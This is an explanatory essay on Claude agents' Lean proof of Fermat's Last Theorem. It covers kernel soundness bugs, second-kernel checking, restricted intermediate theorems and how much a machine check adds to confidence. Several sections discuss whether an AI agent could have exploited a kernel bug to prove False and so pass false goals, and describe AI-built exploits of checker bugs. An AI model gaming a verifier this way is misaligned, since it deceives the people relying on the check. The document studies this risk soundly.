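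VulnCheck's advisory, which rates the problem as medium severity, describes the missing check on names as a fault in both nanoda and Lean's own kernel. De Moura attributes it only to nanoda. Lean's developers did add a related check to the official kernel in August, but as a precaution, not to fix a known soundness bug. De Moura's account is probably more reliable, since his team diagnosed and fixed the bug.

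Oddly, the proof contained exactly the kind of expression that the older nanoda would accept. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available, which fits what happened during the rest of the summer.

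### The fixes in August

Lean 4.33.0 came out on 10 August, the fourth day of Claude's run. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to improve soundness or guard against future errors, including the two July fixes. Three of the others repaired confirmed soundness bugs, only one of which affected comparator users. That bug concerned universe levels, which can contain variables. The kernel did not always detect that a complicated level could equal the level of propositions, for which Lean has special rules.

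Lean 4.33.1 followed on 21 August, four days after the run ended. It closed three more ways to prove `False`, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models.

One of the three errors involves the distinction between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. One proof that a number exists might give 0 as the example, and another might give 1. If the number could be extracted from the proof, these equal proofs would give equal numbers, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel therefore forbids extracting data from proofs. To enforce this rule, it has to check whether a given value is a proof. For some malformed expressions, it could not determine this and treated the value as not being a proof, when it should have rejected the expression.

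Another bug came from how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. The kernel's equality test can miss equalities that hold, so it might accept $a = b$ and $b = c$ but fail to establish $a = c$ directly. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after accepting $a = b$ and $b = c$, it would also accept $a = c$. That answer is correct, but the kernel's answer to the same question could now depend on which comparisons it had already made. An attacker could use this to make the kernel generate an induction principle whose statement and computation rule disagreed. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), an OpenAI agent built two exploits from this bug.

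The last of Selsam's bugs was in Lean's runtime, which counts how many places use each object in memory so that it can free the object when nothing needs it. The count had only 32 bits. An attacker could force it to overflow, make Lean free an object still in use, and turn the resulting corruption into a proof of `False`. This required at least 18 GB of free memory, which Anthropic's machine, with 512 GiB, would have had.

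Nanoda would have been useful against most of the bugs that mattered for checking untrusted proofs:

| Fixed in Lean | Error in the official checker | Would nanoda have accepted the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Unchecked phantom parameters | Only an older version, because of a separate bug |
| 10 August | Unrecognized level of propositions | No |
| 21 August | Inconsistent answers about equality | No |
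| 21 August | Data extracted from a proof | Yes |
| 21 August | Overflow of a memory counter | No |

The August patch also moved Lean's official releases to a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large integers. Older versions of GMP contain bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases. These bugs are outside the kernel's own code, as is the string bug that Trail of Bits exploited, but unlike that bug they would not add an axiom to the list, because the kernel uses GMP's arithmetic directly.

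### Which versions checked the Fermat proof

The July fixes were available before Claude's run began, but the agents probably did not have them. In an assessment written two weeks after the run and included in Anthropic's timeline, Claude describes moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33. Claude counts the changes across all 29,511 proof files, so the move must have come after the agents finished, and they had probably been working in 4.30. If so, the platform's checks used a kernel that still had the Collatz bug.

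Anthropic ran comparator and nanoda on the released files, presumably the ones for Lean 4.33, but the timeline does not show whether the version was 4.33.0 or 4.33.1. Both include the July fixes, but only 4.33.1 includes the three from 21 August. Claude's assessment already mentions the checkers' results, so Anthropic must have run them between about 19 August and the end of the month, and it could have used either version. The `lean-toolchain` file in Anthropic's public repository, *fermats-last-theorem*, should give the exact version, since Lean projects normally record it there.

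The timeline also gives no version number for nanoda and mentions only that Anthropic had added speed patches. The fix for the bug in the Collatz case had been out for about four weeks by then, so a fresh copy would have included it.

In the worst plausible case, Anthropic used Lean 4.33.0 and a copy of nanoda that still allowed data to be extracted from proofs. A proof built to exploit that one bug could then have passed the build, comparator and nanoda. The official kernel in Lean 4.33.1 would have rejected it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (14 September 2026) lists no kernel soundness bugs beyond those already fixed in 4.33.1.

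Buzzard's check probably does not rule out a kernel error. Nanoda is an optional extra in Lean's documentation for comparator, and Buzzard mentions only comparator. If he used the version of Lean that came with the files, he ran the same official kernel as Anthropic, with the same bugs.

### Exploits and accidents

These bugs are much less of a threat to a proof written in good faith. To trigger the Collatz bug by accident, one of Claude's agents would have had to bypass the elaborator and send the kernel a nested type with an ill-typed phantom parameter, and a later proof would have had to rely on a false consequence of that parameter. If an agent had instead made a mathematical mistake, such as misunderstanding a lemma about modular curves, the kernel would still have caught it.

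Selsam's three bugs also require deliberately constructed input. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for a project that only compiles its own code.

Claude's proof counts as untrusted because Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. The record of the run gives some evidence that the agents did not exploit a bug. An agent able to prove `False` could have proved any card on the platform, including false ones. But when agents came across false statements, they found counterexamples or corrected them, and the hardest parts of the theorem were among the last to be proved.

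This evidence is not conclusive, since a single exploit in one difficult card would have left much the same record. Searching the code for programs that send definitions directly to the kernel would help. A computer can do most of that search, and a person would need to read only the places it finds.

A bad proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would also attract less suspicion than a bad disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Kumar's result was astonishing, so people had a reason to look for a trick. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so the conclusion of a new proof would surprise nobody and give them no reason to suspect an error.

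### When a second kernel helps

If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug. In slides from June, Lean (2026) gives this as a reason for having several kernels, since comparing their results can expose an error that running only one would miss.

A second kernel is especially good protection against accidental errors. Suppose each of two kernels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a random mistake. If their bugs are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is one in a million.

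This calculation does not apply to an attacker, who can choose the mistake. In the Collatz case, the official kernel ignored one expression, so the author could put anything there, including something that would fool nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug made such a combination possible. It still took two separate bugs, one of which already had a fix. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel works as long as users keep both kernels up to date.

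The bug that allowed data to be extracted from proofs is more worrying, because one false proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda. Comparing their results would not have exposed it. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, Carneiro's kernel written in Lean, does not have this bug. But lean4lean did have the Collatz bug, because its handling of inductive types was ported from the official kernel, and nanoda is the better second kernel in that case. Running current versions of all three would probably have caught both false proofs.

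Lean4lean also runs on Lean's runtime, so the overflowing memory counter presumably affected it too. Nanoda was safe because it does not use that runtime. For a proof as large as Claude's, it therefore makes sense to choose a second kernel that shares as little software as possible with the first.

### Referees' mistakes and kernel bugs

A kernel bug raises doubts about every proof the kernel has accepted, including all 29,511 of Claude's theorems, whereas a step overlooked by a referee puts at risk one paper and any later work that relies on it.

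These doubts are much easier to resolve. Once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can recheck the old proofs with it. Valid proofs should pass, and the kernel will reject any that depended on the bug. This does not require adapting the source code to a new version of Lean, because an exported proof contains finished terms and no tactics. The corrected kernel can check the same file as long as the format is compatible.

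Lean users can rerun old proofs through a corrected checker, but refereeing has no equivalent. After the problem with Wiles's Euler system came to light, Katz could not rerun his reading of every other paper he had approved to look for similar errors he had missed. The 1993 gap was in the mathematics, and Wiles needed about a year to find a way around it. The fault in the Collatz case was in the checker, so Lean's developers could fix it in an hour without changing any valid proof.

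But rerunning proofs helps only with bugs someone has found, and eight fixes in a month suggest that more may remain. The high number probably reflects better searching more than a sudden decline in the kernel's quality, since the Collatz bug had been there all along. Each fix also makes the next bug harder to find, and several of the August changes added checks against whole classes of error.

Referees and kernels also tend to miss different errors. Katz missed the gap during Wiles's lectures because the mathematics was hard, but a kernel would have caught it. The kernel bugs involved strange definitions and overflowing counters that have nothing to do with elliptic curves. A human expert reading a proof that exploited one would probably notice that it took a bizarre detour and never used the relevant mathematics. But a referee would soon lose patience with thousands of variations on a proof,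 whereas a program can try them all on a kernel and learn from each rejection.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard thinks Lean code provides important evidence that a paper is correct, but that AI-generated code needs further tests first. He wrote it in November, after OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In many of these cases, nobody has yet done those tests systematically. Buzzard disagrees with two imagined readers, one who thinks Lean code guarantees a correct paper and another who thinks soundness bugs and cheating by AI systems make the code nearly worthless.

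Three of OpenAI's papers have since proved wrong because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. Three cases are too few to show that the papers with code are more reliable. But a sign error is the kind of mistake a tired referee can miss, and Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on one.

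## What the intermediate theorems say

If the kernel is sound, all 29,511 theorems in Claude's proof follow from Lean's axioms. But the theorem that the agents called "Ribet" may not be the one Ribet proved, because comparator matched only the final statement against a trusted version. Nobody has compared all the intermediate theorems with the published mathematics.

### Why a strange definition cannot make the final theorem false

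A Lean definition works like an abbreviation. In principle, one could replace every defined name in Claude's proof with its definition and get a much longer proof of the same theorem. The theorem is stated using only whole numbers, addition, powers and inequalities, so none of Claude's own definitions can change its meaning.

A bad definition in the middle makes one part of the proof easier and another part harder. In a very simplified form, the proof has two halves:

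```lean
theorem first  (P : FreyPackage) : Modular P
theorem second (P : FreyPackage) : Modular P → False
```

A Frey package is a supposed counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, put into a form that produces a Frey curve. The term comes from Imperial College London's blueprint, which Claude's proof follows for its opening steps. Together, the two halves prove that no Frey package exists.

If an agent had defined `Modular` so badly that it held for everything, the first half would be trivial, but the second would now state that there are no Frey packages, and the agents would have to prove that without any help from the first. If `Modular` never held, the second half would be trivial, and the agents would have to prove in the first half that there are no Frey packages. Either way, the kernel would not accept the final theorem without that proof. Claude makes the same point in its assessment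 of the proof, writing that its restricted definitions "cannot weaken the final statement".

This protection doesn't extend to theorems whose statements use Claude's definitions. If Claude had set out to prove that every semistable elliptic curve is modular, a definition of "modular" that every curve satisfied would have made the result worthless, and the kernel would still have accepted the proof. So a reader can rely on the Lean proof for Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing any of Claude's definitions, but has to study them before relying on it for anything else.

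### The exposition and the 1995 paper

The referees read Wiles's paper, while Claude's agents followed the Darmon–Diamond–Taylor exposition, which Anthropic describes as a simplified version of Wiles's proof. If the exposition replaced or left out a passage from Wiles's paper, the Lean proof may have no counterpart to it.

The agents did not copy the exposition line by line either. Anthropic's timeline shows one of them on day 5 trying to remember why the Taylor–Wiles argument needs special care at the prime 5. The argument requires a certain cohomology group to be zero, and a closely related group is zero for larger primes but not for 5. The agent went through half-remembered conditions from the two 1995 papers, then reconstructed an argument that it attributed to the exposition. In the difficult case, the group that must be zero could be nonzero only if the group of permutations of five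 objects had a cyclic quotient of order 4. It has none, because its largest commutative quotient has order 2.

A human reviewer remarked that the proof did not use Mazur's usual argument. On day 6, Claude had to reread its own finished statements to find out which one it had used. It agreed with the reviewer and concluded that the proof follows Mazur's 1977 work on rational points of finite order. Claude's impression was that people usually cite his 1978 paper on maps between elliptic curves for this step.

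The Lean proof can't certify every lemma in the literature, because if a lemma were false as printed, the agents would have failed to prove it, corrected the statement and carried on, as they did with false statements of their own. The published code might not show the correction, since Anthropic removed the agents' comments before releasing it. The kernel's check does show that some version of the argument works. Buzzard's understanding is that this version "faithfully follows the early literature", which makes a serious error in that literature very unlikely. However, he was describing the overall route and had not compared every statement.

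### Restricted versions of famous theorems

Claude's agents proved the deep theorems on this route only in the special cases that the argument needs:

| Usual name | General theorem | What Claude's proof needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur | Limits the rational points of finite order on every elliptic curve over the rationals | The Frey curve's mod $p$ representation is irreducible |
| Langlands–Tunnell | Covers a whole class of representations by complex matrices, those with solvable image | The Frey curve's mod 3 representation is modular if it is irreducible |
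| Modularity lifting | Covers a broad family of representations at different primes | The lifts that arise in this argument, at 3 and 5 |
| Ribet | Lowers the level for modular mod $p$ representations in general | The Frey curve's representation goes down to level 2 |

According to the project's internal documentation, none of these results "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". `PROOF-PATH.md` in the public repository describes how strong each named result is as proved.

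Restricting a theorem can save a lot of work. On day 4, an agent examined a lemma about semistable curves that another agent had expected to take a few days. The argument needed a prime whose exponent in the curve's minimal discriminant is not divisible by $p$. For the Frey curve, the prime 2 always works. The minimal discriminant is $2^{-8}(abc)^{2p}$, so if $2^k$ is the largest power of 2 dividing $abc$, the exponent of 2 is $2pk - 8$. An odd prime $p$ cannot divide this, since it would then divide 8. A general semistable curve might have no such prime, and ruling that out requires Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months.

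The completed proof shows that no Frey package exists, so any statement that begins "for every Frey package" is true, whatever follows. For example, it is true both that every Frey curve is modular and that no Frey curve is. The agents could not use this while they were working, because they were still trying to prove that no Frey package exists. Now that the proof is complete, nobody can apply a theorem about Frey packages to an actual curve. Other parts of the proof concern objects that do exist. For example, Mazur proved that a certain quotient of the Jacobian of $X_0(p)$ has only finitely many rational points.

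Claude also notes that the proof treats modularity and semistability as properties of a chosen equation. An elliptic curve has many equations, and a test can give different answers for two of them. For example,

$$y^2 = x^3 + x + 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y^2 = x^3 + 625x + 15625$$

describe the same curve, since substituting $25x$ for $x$ and $125y$ for $y$ turns the second equation into the first. Modulo 5, the first equation still gives an elliptic curve, but the second becomes $y^2 = x^3$, which has a sharp point at the origin. A test for semistability that looked only at the second equation would find a problem at 5 that the curve itself does not have. A general theorem about curves therefore has to specify the best equation or show that the choice makes no difference.

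Claude's own labels do not reliably describe what the code contains. In an update on the night the run finished, Claude listed "the minimal R = T theorem" among the ingredients. The minimal case of lifting covers only curves whose bad primes are all visible modulo 3. If 7 divides $abc$ exactly three times, then 7 is a bad prime of the Frey curve but is invisible modulo 3. The kernel accepted the complete proof, so the proof must either handle such primes somewhere or avoid them, and one has to read the statements to find out which.

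### Asher's comparison with the papers

*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Justin Asher, 2026), published two days after the release, compares selected parts of the code with their sources. For each part, one AI agent compared the statements and constructions in a paper with the Lean code and reported how they corresponded. A second agent then checked the report against the paper and the code, challenged apparent mismatches and looked for Lean declarations that the first had missed. Some of the published examples include corrections from the second agent.

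Asher found that some Lean statements closely match the papers and others are specialized to Frey curves. For other statements, the agents did not establish whether the Lean version corresponds to the one in the papers. None of the differences they investigated was a mathematical error in the literature or in Lean.

This result is useful but limited. Asher chose which parts to compare, so the result does not extend to the rest of the 29,511 theorems. The second agent's instructions also seem better suited to removing false alarms than to finding differences the first agent missed. An agent may also fail to find a theorem that is in the 13 million lines of code because it has an unhelpful name. However, Asher made the comparisons easy to check by linking to a fixed version of the code and giving page numbers in the papers.

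### What "modular" means in Lean

The clearest example in Asher's audit is the definition of a modular elliptic curve. In Lean, a curve over the rationals is modular if it has an equation $W$ with whole-number coefficients, and there is a positive whole number $N$ and a weight 2 cusp form $f$ of level $N$, such that

$$a_\ell(f) = a_\ell(W)$$

for every prime $\ell$ that does not divide $N$ and at which $W$ does not degenerate. As before, $a_\ell(f)$ is a coefficient of the form and $a_\ell(W)$ comes from counting points. The form must also be a normalized eigenform, which means that its first coefficient is 1 and that it behaves simply under a family of operations called Hecke operators.

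Darmon's curve $y^2 + y = x^3 - x^2$ satisfies this definition with $N = 11$ and the unique form of that level. The number $N$ need not be the conductor. The curve also satisfies the definition with $N = 22$ and a suitable form built from the level 11 form, because the definition then imposes no condition at the prime 2.

Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define modularity geometrically, through three equivalent properties. One is that there is a nonconstant map, defined over the rationals, from the modular curve $X_0(N)$ to the elliptic curve, where $N$ is the conductor. For Darmon's curve, $X_0(11)$ is itself an elliptic curve, with the equation

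$$y^2 + y = x^3 - x^2 - 10x - 20,$$

and a map that sends five points to one takes it to Darmon's curve. The other two properties say that the elliptic curve is isogenous to a geometric object $A_f$ built from a modular form $f$. For two elliptic curves, isogenous means that a nonconstant map of this kind connects them.

Mathematicians get from matching coefficients to such a map by combining two results. Eichler and Shimura showed how to build an elliptic curve from a weight 2 form with whole-number coefficients, so that the curve's point counts match the form. Faltings proved in 1983 that two elliptic curves over the rationals are isogenous if their point counts agree at all but finitely many primes. The curve built from the form is therefore isogenous to the original one, which gives the map from $X_0(N)$. Asher's audit did not find a Lean theorem that makes this connection.

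Lean defines modularity by matching coefficients, as introductions to the subject often do. In ordinary mathematics, this is equivalent to the definition that uses a map. But some applications need the map. Number theorists use it, for example, to construct Heegner points, which are special points on elliptic curves. To get the map from the Lean theorem, they would first have to formalize the step from matching coefficients to the map.

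The exposition and the Lean proof also define "modular" differently for a mod $p$ representation. In the exposition, the representation must be isomorphic to one that comes from a modular form. The Lean definition for a Frey package instead requires a modular form whose coefficients are congruent to the Frey curve's point counts. The coefficients can be algebraic integers such as $(1+\sqrt5)/2$, so the congruence is modulo a maximal ideal containing $p$, which plays the role that $p$ plays for whole numbers.

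The audit did not include a Lean proof that these two definitions agree, although the argument is standard. The numbers $a_\ell$ are traces of matrices (sums of their diagonal entries), and for an odd prime $p$ these traces determine an irreducible two-dimensional representation. One of Claude's agents went through this reasoning on day 7 while checking a different statement.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs neither a map from a modular curve nor an isomorphism of representations. Its last step uses level 2, where the only cusp form is zero. The Lean definition requires a normalized form, whose first coefficient is 1, so no form satisfies it at level 2, which gives the contradiction.

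### Which exponents the main argument covers

Buzzard's range for the main argument, given on Xena, is $p \geq 17$, but Anthropic's timeline gives $p = 11$ and $p \geq 17$ for the version of Mazur's argument that Claude used. The difference comes from the last step of that argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the Frey curve's mod $p$ representation is reducible. Because the curve is semistable, either it or a closely related curve has a rational point of order $p$. This gives a rational point $x$ on $X_0(p)$.
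2. The curve $X_0(p)$ has two special points, the cusps $0$ and $\infty$. The point $x$ reduces to $\infty$ modulo 3 and to $0$ modulo another prime $\ell$.
3. Differences between points of $X_0(p)$ give elements of a group, the Jacobian. Mazur found a quotient of it, the Eisenstein quotient, that has only finitely many rational points. The image of $x - \infty$ there must therefore have finite order.
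4. In this setting, an element of finite order that becomes zero modulo 3 or $\ell$ was already zero. So the image of $x - \infty$ is zero. Modulo $\ell$, it is the same as the image of $0 - \infty$, so that image is zero too.
5. But the image of $0 - \infty$ has order equal to the numerator of $(p-1)/12$ in lowest terms. If this numerator is greater than 1, there is a contradiction.

The numerator is 1 exactly when $p - 1$ divides 12, which for primes means 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13. The argument therefore works for 11 but fails for 13:

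| Prime $p$ | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 31 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator of $(p-1)/12$ | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Regular prime? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Buzzard's figure and Anthropic's are compatible. The agents needed another method for 5, 7 and 13 anyway. That method also handles 11, so starting the main argument at 17 was probably simplest.

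The other method is Kummer's. A prime $p$ is regular if it does not divide the class number of the $p$-th cyclotomic field, the number system obtained by adding a complex $p$-th root of 1 to the rationals. The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails there. Kummer's proof factors $x^p + y^p$ in this number system, and regularity ensures the proof works even when unique factorization fails.

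The Lean version took two stages. *Fermat’s Last Theorem for regular primes* (2023), the paper that Buzzard links to, reported work in progress. The team had proved only the "first case", in which $p$ divides none of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and that would not have been enough for Claude's proof. *A complete formalization of Fermat’s Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Best, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2025) added the second case. The main difficulty in that case is Kummer's lemma, which states that for a regular prime $p$, a unit of the cyclotomic integers that is congruent to a whole number modulo $p$ must be a $p$-th power. Many proofs of the lemma use class field theory, which Mathlib lacked, so the team worked from older theorems of Hilbert.

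The theorem that Best and colleagues proved has regularity as a hypothesis, so using it for the exponent 5 requires a proof that 5 is regular. Kummer found a simple test with the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that begins

$$B_2 = \tfrac16,\quad B_4 = -\tfrac1{30},\quad B_6 = \tfrac1{42},\quad B_8 = -\tfrac1{30},\quad B_{10} = \tfrac5{66}.$$

An odd prime $p$ is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers $B_2, B_4, \ldots, B_{p-3}$. This list is empty for 3, and for 5, 7 and 11 every numerator is 1 or −1, so all four primes are regular. The list for 13 adds only $B_{10}$, whose numerator is 5, so 13 is also regular. The first irregular prime is 37, which divides the numerator of $B_{32}$.

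Reservoir's *Kummer's Criterion* describes a separate Lean project that proves this test correct and applies it to small primes. Together with the work of Best and colleagues, the project's results imply Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent from 3 to 100 except 37, 59, 67 and 74. Neither Buzzard nor Anthropic says whether Claude's proof uses this project or shows in some other way that the small primes are regular.

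Mathlib already contained the case of exponent 4 and, as the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* records, a theorem reducing all remaining exponents to odd primes. The proof for regular primes covers 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and the main argument covers every prime from 17 onward. Both cover the five primes from 17 to 31, so there would be no gap even if the main argument started at 37. Readers don't have to check for missing cases themselves, because Claude's final theorem is about every exponent $n \geq 3$, and the kernel would have rejected the proof if the agents had left out 13.

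## What the machine check adds to confidence in an accepted theorem

Claude's Lean proof gives people who already believed Fermat's Last Theorem another reason to believe it. How much that reason adds depends on what they doubted: the theorem itself, Wiles's argument, or any of the results he cites.

### The theorem, the argument and the citations

A theorem can be true even though its proof fails. Fermat's Last Theorem was true even though Wiles's 1993 proof had a gap. The writer Gwern observes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that flawed proofs of true claims seem to be much more common than false claims. One likely reason is that mathematicians usually have other evidence for a claim, such as worked examples, before they try to prove it, and a mistake in the proof doesn't affect that evidence.

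The Lean proof is direct evidence that the theorem is true, whatever Wiles wrote in 1995.

The machine check is weaker evidence for Wiles's argument than for the theorem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalization. The first is to start from a correct Lean statement and a written proof, and produce any Lean proof that compiles. The second is to translate every definition, statement and step so that each keeps its meaning. An AI system can succeed at the first task, which is easier, by changing the argument, so success does not show that the written proof was right. The paper's main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

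Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result is about resolving them in every possible text, so it doesn't rule out a number theorist comparing one paper with its Lean version. Somebody has to make that comparison even if the Lean version builds successfully.

Claude's run was closer to the easier task, since people had specified only the final statement. The evidence about Wiles's argument therefore comes from the resemblance Buzzard and Asher found between the code and the literature. This resemblance is good evidence for the overall plan, from modularity at 3 to level lowering, but much weaker evidence for any particular lemma in the 1995 papers.

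The Lean kernel checked every earlier theorem that the proof uses, which no referee attempted. This rules out a fatal error in the parts of the earlier literature that this route needs, but not in other parts of the general theorems. For example, if Mazur's work contained an error that affected only points of order 13, the Lean proof would probably not reveal it, because Claude's main argument starts at 17.

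### Buzzard's verdict and Anthropic's case

Buzzard's figure of 99.9%, which he repeated on Xena, is about the proof, so his doubt about the theorem itself should be smaller.

Buzzard knows the subject well, as an insider. In his slides for *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he describes himself as a student of Taylor and a "grand-student" of Wiles. He begins his case there for formalizing the theorem by admitting that "Everyone knows the proof is fine." He partly blames formalization for his remaining doubt, because it has made him more paranoid than most of his colleagues about the mathematical literature. He concluded that the Lean proof mathematically "tells us essentially nothing" because he had so little doubt to begin with that he had almost nothing to learn from it.

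Anthropic hardly disputes this. In its announcement, it describes the checking as the new part and justifies the work mostly by its promise for other mathematics. If an AI system can formalize a proof this deep in 11 days, it can probably check whole chains of published results, catching errors in old papers and saving referees time on new ones. Buzzard agrees, and expects machines to go through the Langlands program, the large body of theorems and conjectures that includes Langlands–Tunnell, and flag every incomplete argument.

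The work needed to formalize a major proof has fallen sharply. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years. As recently as 2021, Buzzard told pure mathematicians in *What is the point of computers?* that they would have to build the database of important results in their fields themselves, because computer scientists didn't know the mathematics. Claude's run used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes), which is still expensive. But Anthropic also describes a small experiment in which agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

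### How much doubt the check removes

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how both sides can be right. Nobody has measured any of these numbers:

- Before the Lean proof, there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fermat's Last Theorem was false. This borrows Buzzard's doubt about the proof, so it is probably too high.
- If the theorem were false, there was a 1 in 100 chance that Claude would still have produced a Lean proof that passed every check, for example because of a kernel bug.
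- If the theorem were true, Claude was certain to produce a proof that passed.

Now imagine 100,000 theorems in this position. Of these, 100 are false and 99,900 are true. The checks accept one of the false theorems and all of the true ones, so one accepted theorem in 99,901 is false. As a formula,

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.01}{0.001 \times 0.01 + 0.999 \times 1} \approx 0.00001.$$

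The machine check reduces doubt about the theorem a hundredfold, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, but this raises confidence by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from 99.9% to 99.999%.

A better checker would barely increase that gain. If the chance of wrongly accepting a proof were 1 in 1,000, the remaining doubt would be about 1 in a million, but confidence would rise by only 0.0999 percentage points. Even a perfect checker could add only 0.1 percentage points, because the initial doubt was only 0.1%.

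The assumption that Claude was certain to succeed matters little. If Claude had only an even chance of proving a true theorem, the remaining doubt would double to about 1 in 50,000.

The starting doubt matters much more. Keeping the other two assumptions gives:

| Doubt before the check | Doubt after the check | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.099 percentage points |
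| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 percentage points |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 900 | 9.9 percentage points |

People can reasonably start from different rows. The machine check adds little for a number theorist who has worked with modularity lifting for years, but it can add more for someone who can't follow the mathematics, has to rely on experts, and may be less than 99.9% sure that they are right.

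The machine check gives an outsider a second authority, whose mistakes have little to do with those of number theorists. The outsider still has to rely on others, however. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results, but does not consider himself to know them until he has studied the proofs. By that standard, very few people know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, with or without Lean.

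### The Kepler conjecture

Formalization has tested several other results that experts believed or had refereed. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid commonly used to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with a long text and three major pieces of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a dozen referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations.

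The proof of the Kepler conjecture did not appear in full until 2006. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams, Bauer and colleagues, 2015) attributes the delay to the referees' difficulties. Hales had already announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, in January 2003. The team finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

Formal verification confirmed the Kepler conjecture, but the original proof needed corrections. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), which members of the verification project published while the work was under way, lists errata in the original. One part of the proof depended on a computer-generated list of thousands of graphs, each of which might have led to a counterexample. The formal check confirmed that the list was complete and also cut it from 5,128 graphs to 2,771, so nearly half had been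 unnecessary.

If we take the refereeing panel's 99% certainty about the proof of the Kepler conjecture at face value, the formal proof of that conjecture removed about ten times as much doubt as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Kepler formal proof also checked the calculations, which the referees could not check.

### The liquid tensor experiment

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist in Bonn, asked for a machine check of one of his own proofs because he still had small doubts about it. The proof was of a difficult theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, which he and Dustin Clausen needed in order to rebuild parts of analysis on more algebraic foundations. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof, and he thought the theorem might be his most important. In December 2020 he wrote on Buzzard's blog that he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the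 world were reading the theory, but as far as he knew they had all stopped before this proof.

Within six months, a team led by Johan Commelin had checked the part that worried Scholze, and in July 2022 they finished checking the whole theorem in Lean. The argument was right, apart from some minor imprecision.

One problem that caused trouble for a while involved norms defined by an infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers. A set need not contain its infimum. For example, the infimum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is 0, which is not in the set. The written proof had not dealt with this properly, and Scholze thought a human checker would probably have missed it. The repair needed only small changes.

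Scholze's proof came from mathematicians about as talented as those behind Wiles's, but hardly anyone had read it. The Lean proof therefore gave him and everyone else the first complete check of the argument by anyone other than its authors.

### A false lemma behind crystalline cohomology

The Imperial College project found an error in much older work. Its modern route to Fermat's Last Theorem uses crystalline cohomology, a theory from the 1960s and 1970s for studying equations modulo a prime $p$. The theory needs something like $x^n/n!$ in number systems where one cannot divide by $n!$. Modulo $p$, for instance, $p!$ is 0. Mathematicians therefore use divided powers, which are functions $\gamma_n$ that follow the same rules as $x^n/n!$, such as

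$$\gamma_m(x)\,\gamma_n(x) = \binom{m+n}{m}\,\gamma_{m+n}(x).$$

Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing the theory of divided powers, using the work of Norbert Roby. Roby had constructed an algebra $\Gamma_A(M)$ from any module $M$ over a ring $A$ and argued that it has divided powers. Most people who use the construction don't examine its details. In December 2024 Buzzard reported on his blog that a lemma in Roby's 1965 paper seemed to be false.

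Roby had misquoted his own earlier result. That result describes what happens when one replaces the ring $A$ by a larger ring $R$:

$$\Gamma_A(M) \otimes_A R \;\cong\; \Gamma_R(M \otimes_A R).$$

When he applied it, he left out one of the two tensor products, so his proof that the algebra has divided powers failed. Later authors had built crystalline cohomology on that proof.

Experts did not think the theory was in danger, because people had used it for decades and a false foundation would have led to visible contradictions. Brian Conrad soon pointed Buzzard to a different argument, in an appendix from a 1978 book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. When Buzzard later told Ogus the story, Ogus replied that the appendix also had several errors, but he thought he knew how to fix them. The appendix covers in 15 pages what takes over 100 pages in full detail. *A Formalization of Divided Powers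 in Lean* (2025), by Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, describes a Lean version of the basic theory.

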